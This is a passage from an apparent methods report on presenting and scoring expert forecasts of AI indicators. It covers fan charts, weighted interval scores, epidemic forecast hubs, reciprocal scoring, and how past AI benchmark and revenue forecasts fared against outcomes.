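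Several of the economists in Aikman and Barwell's collection disagreed. Charles Goodhart pointed out that there are a huge number of possible scenarios, and that choosing among them is surely even more ad hoc than drawing a fan. Kate Barker thought the charts had probably outlived their time but doubted that scenarios could convey uncertainty as flexibly. Aikman himself objected that it is unclear how to hold a committee to account for its scenarios, whereas anyone can check over the years whether outcomes fall inside a fan chart's bands as often as they should. His objection is the most important one for forecasts of AI.

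The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all of Bernanke's recommendations, and it adopted a scenario-based approach in 2025, according to Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*. Reuters (2026) reported that the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios in April 2026 because of the Iran war. By November it had a central projection again. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) sets two scenarios beside that projection, one with much higher energy prices and one with weaker demand, and simulates how interest rates might respond in each. Its overview gives no probability for either scenario, which is the difficulty Aikman foresaw. The report still contains shaded bands, such as the 80% interval in a chart of how extreme weather might affect food prices.

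Most of Bernanke's criticism concerns how one committee chose its numbers. A panel that asks each expert for quantiles can explain how it produced its bands. His point about fan charts for different variables still applies to separate charts of AI use and unemployment.

### What readers take from the bands

In *Anchors aweigh*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed inflation forecasts for imaginary economies to 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts, including economics students, financial journalists and central bank staff. Each person saw five forecasts, each for a different economy and in a different format. The six formats were a single line, a fan chart with 70% and 90% bands, a 99% range, a box plot, a dot plot of nine forecasters' predictions, and a "speedometer" with a dial for each period. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers.

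One question asked how likely inflation was to fall within a stated range, with answers in brackets such as 50–74%. About half of the public chose the right bracket from the fan chart, compared with 42% for the box plot and the speedometer; the other half chose a wrong bracket or gave no answer. About 80% of experts read the fan chart correctly. McMahon and colleagues conclude that fan charts work best overall. On their combined accuracy score, with equal weight on the center and the uncertainty, speedometers did slightly better than fan charts with the public (0.73 against 0.71), but people found speedometers the hardest to understand.

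The bands did not distract people from the center. About 80% of the public found the most likely value in every format. The experiment did not test whether the central line distracts people from the bands, because every fan included the line. The six formats also left out *sample paths*, which are simulated futures drawn as separate lines. Sample paths would show jumps and stalls that bands can't, but an analyst can draw them only after asking experts how the values at different dates are linked.

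Leaving out the bands misled people more. Half of the public thought the single line conveyed little uncertainty, although it contained no information about uncertainty. The dots in the dot plot showed how far forecasters disagreed, but many people, including some of the experts, took them to mean that the outcome was fairly certain. More than three-quarters of the public read a specific probability off the single line or the dot plot, though neither chart contained one.

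A second experiment tested what happens when forecasts turn out wrong. Each participant in a representative UK sample did the task twice, giving 1,600 observations in total. Participants studied twelve years of inflation, gave their own forecasts, and then saw a central bank's forecast as either a line or a fan. Next they learned the first year's outcome, which differed from the forecast by a random amount, and then saw an updated forecast. At first, 65% of people gave a two-year forecast within half a percentage point of the central bank's. That share rose to 90% when they saw its forecast, fell back to 65% after they learned the first year's outcome, and recovered to 84% after the update.

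At first, people who saw a line kept their expectations 0.03 percentage points closer to the forecast than people who saw a fan chart. After a large forecast miss, in which inflation rose away from the bank's longer-range forecast, those who had seen the fan chart stayed 0.25 points closer than those who had seen the line. A panel forecasting AI indicators that expects to publish again and sometimes be wrong has the same reason to show its uncertainty from the start.

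The fan charts did much less to reduce overprecision. McMahon and colleagues asked for bounds that would "almost certainly" include the true value, but most people gave a range narrower than the middle half of past inflation rates. Seeing a 90% fan widened their ranges by about a tenth of the width of that middle half, while a 70% fan had no clear effect at that stage. This modestly supports publishing a 90% band as well as a 50% one, provided the experts were asked for the outer quantiles.

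### Drawing the answer

An expert who draws quantiles over the plotted history can see at once whether the bands widen with the horizon or contain an odd kink. Someone who copied the same three numbers for every date will notice three flat lines. Goldstein and Rothschild's participants did better when they drew their answers, though they used a single chart with no time axis.

Software can show the expert an empty chart to fill in or a finished fan to adjust. Members of the Bank's committee started from a fan based on past errors and rarely changed its width, perhaps because they agreed with it or perhaps because it was easier to leave alone. In McMahon and colleagues' second experiment, the form came with a range of 1.4 percentage points filled in, and many participants seem to have simply accepted it. When they saw the central bank's forecast, many of them changed the range, mostly to a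 narrower one. An empty chart is therefore safer for a first answer.

The scale of the vertical axis can also affect the forecast. An expert who draws a straight line through the work-hours figures for late 2024 (4.1%) and the second quarter of 2026 (6.3%) and extends it to the end of 2030 gets 13% on a linear axis and 23% on a logarithmic one. The coronavirus experiments found that people extrapolating in their heads tend to draw a nearly straight line, so the choice of axis could nearly double the forecast. A log axis protects against exponential growth bias because it makes growth at a constant rate easy to draw, but anyone who expects a slowdown has to bend the line deliberately. The line on a log axis can also run past 100%, which is impossible for a share of work hours.

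The range of the axis affects the width of the bands. An interval from 9% to 28% fills almost two-thirds of the height of a chart that ends at 30%, but less than a fifth of one that ends at 100%. An expert who judges by eye may think the interval looks much too wide on the first chart and too narrow on the second. A chart that ends at 30% also rules out every higher answer, much as a scale that omitted falling prices kept home buyers from predicting them.

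How much history a chart shows matters most when growth has changed pace. A chart of METR's task lengths that begins in 2024 shows only the recent trend of doubling about every four months. One that begins in 2019 also shows the earlier trend of doubling every seven months, which an expert might expect to return.

These effects are plausible, and an organizer could measure their size in a panel of AI experts by giving half the panel a linear axis and half a log axis, or by varying where the history begins. The software should display the numbers beside the drawing for the expert to confirm, because a slip of a few millimeters on a log axis can change a forecast by a large multiple.

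### LEAP's charts and what a caption must state

LEAP's main charts look like fan charts, but their bands show how much the experts disagree, not how unsure each expert is. At each date, Murphy and colleagues take every expert's median forecast and plot the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of those medians. If every expert gave a median forecast of 18% for 2030, the bands would shrink to a single point there, even if each expert thought 5% and 50% quite possible.

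The caption warns that the series "are not confidence intervals", but readers could easily miss this, and the warning is lost when someone copies the chart into a slide. Someone who mistook the middle half of the experts' medians for a 50% interval would get a range for work hours in 2030 almost a quarter narrower than the pooled distribution's. The error is probably larger for earlier dates, when disagreement among the experts accounts for less of the total uncertainty.

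The report shows pooled distributions for two questions, on separate charts. Murphy and colleagues scaled those curves to the same peak height, so a wide curve covers more area than a narrow one even though both contain 100% of the probability. It would be clearer to draw the main fan from the pooled distribution and mark the spread of the medians with thin lines.

The caption of any fan chart should state:

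- whether the bands come from one expert's distribution, a pooled distribution or the spread of experts' medians;
- the probability in each band, if it has one, and that it applies to each date separately;
- whether the central line is a median, a mean or the most likely value;
- which dates the experts answered for, and how the analyst filled in the dates between and any quantiles the experts didn't give;
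- when the experts answered, and what history they saw;
- any assumption they had to make. In August 2022, the Bank's forecast of high inflation and a long recession assumed that the government would do nothing more about energy bills, which hardly anyone expected.

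## Scoring forecasts at many dates, as the epidemic forecast hubs do

It takes many outcomes to tell whether accurate fan charts reflect skill or luck, and epidemiologists get new outcomes every week. In the United States, dozens of teams forecast influenza and COVID-19 through *forecast hubs*, which collect forecasts in a common format, publish them and score them. Most of these forecasts come from computer models and cover only the next few weeks, but the scoring works equally well for people's forecasts of AI indicators.

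### How a hub works

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a flu forecasting challenge, now called FluSight, in every season but one since 2013–14. In April 2020 it set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hub collected forecasts of deaths. Each team had a weekly deadline to forecast the deaths that each state would report one, two, three and four weeks ahead, and gave 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for each number. The hub told teams in advance that it would take the outcomes from Johns Hopkins University's count.

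Every forecast went into a public archive. By May 2022 the archive held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. About 6% of the submissions that Cramer and colleagues evaluated were sent or changed more than a day after the deadline. In each case the teams had to state publicly that they were correcting a coding error and had used no newer data.

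The hub adds two forecasts of its own. The *baseline model* uses last week's number as its median for every coming week and bases its spread on past week-to-week changes. The *ensemble* combines the teams' forecasts one quantile at a time, so its 75% quantile is the median of the teams' 75% quantiles.

### The weighted interval score

Hubs judge forecasts mainly by the weighted interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain. Take an interval from l to u that should miss the outcome with probability α, so that α is 0.5 for a 50% interval. Its interval score is

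IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the interval to the outcome, if it lies outside)

For a forecast with median m and K such intervals, and an outcome y, the weighted interval score is

WIS = [½|y − m| + (α₁/2) IS₁ + … + (α_K/2) IS_K] / (K + ½)

Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the forecast. LEAP's experts give a median and one 50% interval, for which the formula simplifies to

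WIS = |y − m|/3 + (u − l)/6 + ⅔ × (distance outside the interval)

Suppose an expert gives quantiles of 9%, 18% and 28% for the share of work hours that AI assists, and the outcome is 35%. The median is 17 points too low, which adds 5.67 to the score. The interval is 19 points wide, which adds 3.17, and the outcome lies 7 points above the interval, which adds 4.67. The total score is 13.5.

The same score can be calculated one quantile at a time. For a quantile with probability p, the *quantile loss* is p for each point by which the outcome exceeds the answer, or 1 − p for each point by which it falls short. The weighted interval score is the average of twice these losses:

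| Quantile | Answer | Outcome minus answer | Loss per point | Loss | Twice the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 26 | 0.25 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 50% | 18 | 17 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 75% | 28 | 7 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 10.5 |
| Average | | | | | 13.5 |

This version shows why forecasters score best by reporting what they believe. Raising the 75% quantile by one point adds 0.25 to the penalty if the outcome is below it and subtracts 0.75 if the outcome is above. These changes balance on average when the outcome is three times as likely to be below as above, which is what a 75% quantile means. Any other answer gives a worse expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*.

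A second expert with the same median but quantiles of 15%, 18% and 21% would score 16 if the outcome was 35%, worse than the first expert's 13.5. If the outcome was 20%, the second expert would score 1.7 and the first 3.8. The score rewards narrow intervals only when the outcome falls inside or near them. An expert who answered 18% for all three quantiles would be scored on the distance between 18% and the outcome.

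The main alternative score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. An analyst with only three quantiles has to assume a curve to calculate that probability, and a forecast that gave the outcome no chance scores minus infinity. Until the 2018–19 season, FluSight used a more lenient version that gave full credit for probability placed near the outcome. But Bracher and colleagues point out that this version isn't proper, so a forecaster could gain by reporting something other than their real beliefs.

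### Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models, including the baseline and the ensemble, on US deaths over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. They expressed each model's error relative to the baseline's, so values below 1 are better than the baseline. Five of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Relative error | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
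|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 22% | 52% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 46% | 87% |

The ensemble had the lowest error, although it gave the best forecast for a given week and place less often than any other model. It was the only model that ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Ten of the 28 models, counting the baseline itself, did no better than the baseline.

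A model's coverage can be a poor guide to its error. The USC model's intervals were far too narrow, but the average error of its medians was 25% lower than the baseline's. The epiforecasts model had coverage close to the baseline's, but its average error was three times as large. A panel that published only its coverage would hide this difference.

Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead, and for the two teams that forecast every state 20 weeks ahead, the error was 2.9 to 4 times the one-week error. The largest part of that increase came from outcomes that were higher than forecast. For most models, coverage hardly changed between one and four weeks. More models beat the baseline at four weeks (19) than at one week (11), probably because the baseline forecast, "the same as last week", gets worse the longer an epidemic has to change.

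### Turning points

Case forecasts were much less reliable than death forecasts. Deaths follow cases, so forecasters can use a rise in cases to predict deaths, but they have no equally clear early sign of a rise in cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts. Only seven of 22 teams' models beat the baseline for states and territories. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals.

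Teams generally predicted too few cases while numbers were rising and too many while numbers were falling. They predicted further increases most often at the peak. The CDC stopped posting the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, most places' outcomes were outside the 95% interval at every horizon. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that the combined case forecast failed to beat a simple baseline three and four weeks ahead in those countries.

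Such moments matter most, but Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring forecasters only on them could reward models that regularly predict dramatic change, even when none comes. Scoring AI forecasts only on the indicators that had grown surprisingly fast would have the same effect. The organizers should choose the scored questions before they know the answers.

The pattern recurred in later flu seasons. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) found that the ensemble's one-week-ahead 95% intervals contained only 29% of observed values in one week of November 2022, as hospital admissions surged. According to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), that season's ensemble missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. It still ranked seventh of 39 models and was one of 12 that consistently beat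 the baseline in every jurisdiction.

*Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) announced that a Google AI model came first in that evaluation. This is stronger evidence than Google's earlier result for COVID-19, because teams submit flu forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reported that 14 forecasting strategies, most of them generated by AI, beat the COVID-19 hub's ensemble, but that test was retrospective and covered only three forecast dates.

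Giving more weight to recently successful models has had mixed results. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026), weights based on the previous six weeks improved the median ensemble in two flu seasons and made it worse in the third. Some weighting scheme beat equal weights every season, but it wasn't the same scheme each time, so nobody could have known in advance which to choose.

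### Scoring on a log scale

When a quantity grows exponentially, the ordinary score penalizes overestimating growth more than underestimating it by the same factor. Suppose an AI company's revenue rises from $25 billion to $100 billion in four years. A forecaster who expected one doubling instead of two would have predicted $50 billion, an error of $50 billion. One who expected three doublings would have predicted $200 billion, an error of $100 billion. Both misjudged growth by one doubling, but the second forecaster gets twice the penalty.

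Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend also taking the logarithm of the forecast and the outcome before calculating the score. Both revenue forecasters then have an error of ln 2, or 0.69. This is the error in the average logarithmic growth rate (0.17 a year) times the four years, so scoring a level question on a log scale also tests how well the expert judged the rate.

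A log scale also changes which questions count most in an average score. On the ordinary scale, these are the ones about large countries and epidemic peaks. The log scale penalizes forecasts more for missing an upswing while numbers are low, and less for overshooting a peak. In European COVID-19 forecasts, the choice of scale changed the models' overall rankings, although the European hub's ensemble stayed first. In Mathis and colleagues' flu data, the same five models led on both scales.

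Forecasts and outcomes should be transformed before they are scored. Taking the logarithm of the finished score instead makes it improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models then did best. Dividing each error by the outcome to get a percentage error can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs, because they don't know the divisor in advance. The transformation must be fixed beforehand and preserve the order of the values. The logarithm is a good choice for revenue and compute. For shares, such as the share of work hours, the log-odds scale also meets these conditions and treats values near 0% and 100% alike.

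### A weekly panel of human experts

In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich tested human judgment with 13 weekly surveys between February and May 2020. 41 infectious-disease modelers took part, about 19 each week. Every survey asked them to forecast how many US cases officials would have reported by that weekend.

The median of the pooled forecast was on average 51% below the outcome in the first four surveys and 2.5% above it in the other nine. The experts began receiving weekly feedback on March 9, which may have helped, but the epidemic's growth also slowed and the question format changed. In each of the first five surveys, the typical expert did worse than an imaginary "unskilled forecaster" who spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest values that anyone had suggested.

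The pooled forecast was much more reliable than the individual experts' forecasts. It ranked in the top half of forecasts on 36 of 44 questions, and its 90% intervals contained all 13 weekly case counts, although Recchia and colleagues note that two of its 80% intervals missed in March. McAndrew and Reich suggest that the 90% intervals may have been too wide. They also found that weighting experts by past performance did not significantly improve the pooled forecast, because the same experts didn't do well from one survey to the next.

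This study is the closest of all the hub research to an AI panel, because people with little data were judging something that grew exponentially. It supports pooling panelists' probabilities and giving them quick feedback. But the experts' early forecasts were far too low even less than a week ahead, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of an AI panel's medians for 2030.

### What an AI panel can copy

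The hubs learn quickly because they have many outcomes. Fifty states, four horizons and 79 weeks give nearly 16,000 scored forecasts for a single model. A panel with 20 yearly AI indicators would have 200 after a decade, and one burst of AI progress could move most of them in the same direction. The hubs' outcomes are correlated too, but they at least include several separate epidemic waves.

AI indicators also change definition more often. Health data aren't perfectly stable either. The US government paused mandatory hospital reporting in May 2024, and Frutos and colleagues left later outcomes out of their scores. But a hub that loses a month of data loses only a small part of its record, while an AI panel that relies on a yearly survey may lose its only outcome for an indicator if the survey's wording changes.

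Questions about figures due within weeks would give a panel more outcomes to be scored against. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of AI and human forecasters, produces such questions with little effort by using software to fill in templates from public data series. A new entrant gets a preliminary rank once at least 225 of its questions have resolved, typically after about ten days. A panel forecasting AI indicators could use the same templates.

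The archive is the easiest part of the forecast hubs to copy. The organizers should save every expert's quantiles, the date of the answer and the past data the expert saw, under a code instead of a name. If they keep only the panel's medians, nobody can later compute a weighted interval score for each expert or try another way of combining the answers. A common deadline would stop late respondents from benefiting from news that others hadn't seen.

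The baseline needs to change. "Same as last time" is a fair rival for next week's flu admissions, but almost anyone can beat it on an indicator that has been rising for years. A *trend baseline* instead assumes that recent growth will continue. The share of work hours that AI assists rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in the 18 months to the second quarter of 2026. The same proportional growth over the next 18 months would take it to 9.7% at the end of 2027. Suppose the outcome is 9%, and assume some plausible intervals for the two baselines:

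| Forecast for the end of 2027 | 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 7%, 8%, 10% | 0.83 |
| Flat baseline | 5.8%, 6.3%, 6.8% | 2.53 |
| Trend baseline | 8%, 9.7%, 11.5% | 0.82 |

The expert's error is a third of the flat baseline's but slightly larger than that of the trend, which someone could extrapolate in a spreadsheet.

The organizers have to publish the trend rule before the outcome is known, because a straight line through the same two figures gives 8.5% instead of 9.7%. They can set the width of the intervals by applying the rule to earlier dates and measuring its errors. A new indicator has too little history for this, so they would have to use typical errors from similar series.

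Missing answers can also distort average scores. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that in the 2024–25 flu season, one model ranked first of 36 by its average score but only eleventh by relative score, which compares models on the forecasts they have in common. Two seasons earlier, according to Mathis and colleagues' data, the same model submitted 76% of the possible forecasts. Its average score was 10% better than the baseline's, but its relative score was 5% worse, probably because it had missed some of the harder forecasts. Experts who skip the AI questions they find difficult would get the same advantage from a plain average.

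### Rewarding honesty about distant dates

Under a proper score, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, however distant the date, but this only motivates people who care about the score. To someone who discounts future money at 5% a year, a $1,000 prize payable in 2050 is worth about $310 in 2026, and less if they doubt the organizers will still exist to pay it. Many experts would answer honestly without a prize, but they would have little reason to spend an extra hour on the question.

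Payment for a forecast at any date should depend on its score rather than on the expert's rank. If only the most accurate of 300 experts wins a prize, an answer close to everyone else's has almost no chance of winning, so experts have an incentive to exaggerate. Paying each expert a fixed sum minus an amount proportional to the score avoids this.

The simplest way to avoid a long wait for results is to pay for forecasts of the same indicator's value at earlier dates. This rewards careful thought about the near future, but it can't reward the beliefs that matter most for 2040, such as where AI adoption will level off.

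Organizers can also pay experts for how accurately they predict another group's median answer, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. For a question about 2050, a panel in 2027 could predict the median forecast that a separate group of judges will give in 2032. The judges will have seen five more years of data, and the panel gets paid after five years instead of 23.

However, the judges' median can't simply replace the outcome in the score. Suppose an expert's forecast for 2050 is a normal curve centered on 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the expert thinks that news before 2032 will typically move the judges' median by 8 points. An honest 50% interval for the outcome is 50% plus or minus 13.5 points, but the interval that scores best against the judges' median is only plus or minus 5.4 points. A panel paid this way would appear much surer about 2050 than it was.

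One solution is to ask each judge for a full distribution, pool the distributions, and draw a random value from the pool to serve as the outcome. If the expert trusts the judges to be well calibrated, that value is as uncertain as the real outcome, so answering honestly again gives the expert the best expected score. Averaging the score over many draws removes the luck of any single draw.

The deeper weakness is that experts earn money for predicting the judges' opinions. An expert who has good reasons to expect 60% but thinks the judges will say 30% earns the most by answering close to 30%. If the judges share a bias, such as expecting too little AI progress, the method rewards experts with the same bias. Paying the judges to predict a still later group doesn't help unless some group in the chain is eventually scored on the real outcome.

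Organizers can limit the damage by choosing judges who aren't on the panel, giving them the evidence collected since the first survey, and hiding the panel's medians until they have answered. Otherwise the judges may anchor on the forecasts they are supposed to assess. Most of the prize money should still go to questions that real data will settle.

For distant dates, the panel should answer two questions: "What do you expect in 2050?" and "What will the judges expect when we ask them in 2032?" Experts would earn money only on the second. If an expert's two answers differ widely, the expert believes that the judges will still be wrong in 2032, and the organizers should ask why.

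## How expert forecasts of AI indicators have turned out

Far fewer AI forecasts than flu forecasts can be checked against outcomes, but there are enough for a preliminary assessment. Benchmark scores and company revenue have mostly risen faster than forecasters expected. Effects on the wider economy have so far been small, as most forecasters expected.

Most of the record comes from the 2022 tournament (XPT), from LEAP, from a survey by the website AI Digest that Epoch AI reviewed, and from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Todd, a LEAP panelist, compiled much of the comparison for LEAP. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge of people who expected slower progress, although he does score his own misses.

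| Indicator and target date | Who forecast | When | Median forecast (interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | XPT experts | 2022 | 21%, 25% and 44% chance of the outcome | happened |
| The same | XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 9%, 7% and 20% chance | happened |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | XPT experts; superforecasters | 2022 | 9%; 2% chance of the outcome | July 2025 |
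| RE-Bench (machine learning research), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | around the start of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | same | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | same | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | same | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | same | 40% | 40.7% |
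| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | same | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | same | 2% | 0.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | LEAP experts | 2025 | 31% | 40% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | LEAP experts | 2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Work hours assisted by AI, end of 2025 | LEAP experts | 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
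| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | LEAP experts | late 2025 | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Task length at 50% success, end of 2026 | Ajeya Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours (60% interval: 15–40) | about 12 hours by March 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters | 2025–26 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

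### The 2022 tournament

The XPT's 169 participants answered 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 whose outcomes were known by September 2025. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests exam knowledge in many subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages.

If the experts' 21%, 25% and 44% are the chances they gave to a score at least as high as the one reached, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average 50%. The experts' figures average 30%, which is only a mild miss on three related questions. The superforecasters' figures average 12%, which is a more serious miss.

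The olympiad result surprised both groups more. If the four outcomes were independent, the probability of all four implied by the experts' forecasts would have been 0.2%. If the outcomes depended entirely on one common cause, it could have been as high as 8.6%, the probability the experts gave to the least likely of the four. The right figure is somewhere between, since a model that improves at one kind of mathematics usually improves at others.

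The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount. So the tournament's low AI forecasts don't reflect general pessimism about new technology.

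Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than the trend rule. However, many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. We can infer little from this result about how the "no change" rule would have done on AI benchmarks, where it would obviously have been a poor forecast.

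### One-year forecasts for 2025

AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group expected unusually fast progress. The group's median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high for SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low for Cybench.

These misses differ more on the log-odds scale than in percentage points. On that scale, Cybench scores rose almost twice as much as the median respondent expected, while SWE-bench scores rose only half as much as expected. Respondents therefore underestimated progress on hacking about as much as they overestimated progress on coding.

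Epoch AI read the respondents' written reasons for their forecasts. On Cybench, some didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous, so they were partly forecasting which scores companies would publish. On SWE-bench, respondents argued that companies were optimizing for the benchmark and that scores rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI thinks those arguments were broadly right, and it can't fully explain why scores stopped near 81%.

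Epoch AI's review first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%. The correction increased the forecast error from 6 percentage points to nearly 13, which is another reason to specify the version of the data in advance.

The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, or about $16 billion. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion would have given $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion, so the outdated baseline explains about 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, when many respondents were extrapolating two- to threefold growth.

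Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. On weapons, many had argued that models wouldn't devise new threats, but the rating also rises if a model substantially helps a person with basic training. A fourth question, about persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

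People who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on this survey than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance.

### LEAP's first results and its revisions

LEAP's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was nine percentage points too low. The record then rose from about 40% to 94% by September 2026. On the log-odds scale, that is roughly eight times the yearly pace that the experts' medians for 2025 and 2027 implied. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% by 2030.

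On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), Todd puts the record at 53% by the end of 2025, far above the median expert's forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. GPT-5.2's score of 33%, which may come from a different set of problems, was a smaller advance than it looked. According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's post, the best earlier models had each solved one of 15 problems but together had solved three, while GPT-5.2 solved five.

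The experts' median forecast for the share of work hours was 4%, but the actual share at the end of 2025 was 5.7%. Even so, they apparently expected growth that was too fast. They had forecast a doubling from the outdated baseline, whereas the revised figures rose by only 39% in the year to late 2025.

The task-length question closes at the end of December 2026, but by May the record was within 20 minutes of the experts' median forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may measure a model some time after its release or not at all, so whether a forecast for a fixed date proves right depends partly on METR's schedule. Todd predicted six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and thought in October that this was on track.

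He had less success elsewhere. By his own count, the outcomes of three of his five LEAP forecasts fell inside his intervals, and the other two forecasts were far too low. He gives his FrontierMath forecast as 32% for the end of 2026, but he probably means the end of 2025, because he calls himself more bullish than most and 32% for the end of 2026 would have been well below the median expert's path.

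LEAP has since repeated one question from its first survey. It asked panelists to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Nine months later, among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found these changes:

| Group | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
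|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters' average answer changed the most and ended up close to the experts' initial average. But the averages hide many individual changes that partly cancelled out. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. Panelists seem to have treated the benchmark surprises as fairly weak evidence about AI's effect on society.

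### Forecasts that were right or too fast

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. That outcome is a weak test of anyone's views, because people who expected very fast AI progress also expected little economic effect this soon. Todd himself wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while.

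*AI 2027* is a better test, because it made many dated predictions and expected much more progress than most experts did. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026 their preliminary figure was 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives a range of 70–90%, depending on which quantities they include and how they average them.

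The individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. The scenario had SWE-bench scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months later than predicted. Its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but by then Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

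Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and some of their choices affected the results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the first result from 65% to 75%. For the later range, they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, so the improvement isn't entirely due to faster progress. They had also published a task-length graph that contained an error. Actual progress was 104% as fast as the curve their model should have produced, but only 66% as fast as the curve they published.

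In August, AI's speed-up of AI research was one of the quantities furthest behind the scenario. In November, after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put a closely related measure five months ahead of the scenario. Most of this shift came from a change in the evidence rather than from three months of progress in AI research, since nobody can yet measure the speed-up the way they measure a benchmark score.

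*AI 2027* also overestimated public attention to AI, which its authors call their biggest predictive error. AI Digest's respondents overestimated it too. The authors suspect they chose a poor indicator, because AI seems to be on people's minds more than it was a year ago, but the survey they used shows no change.

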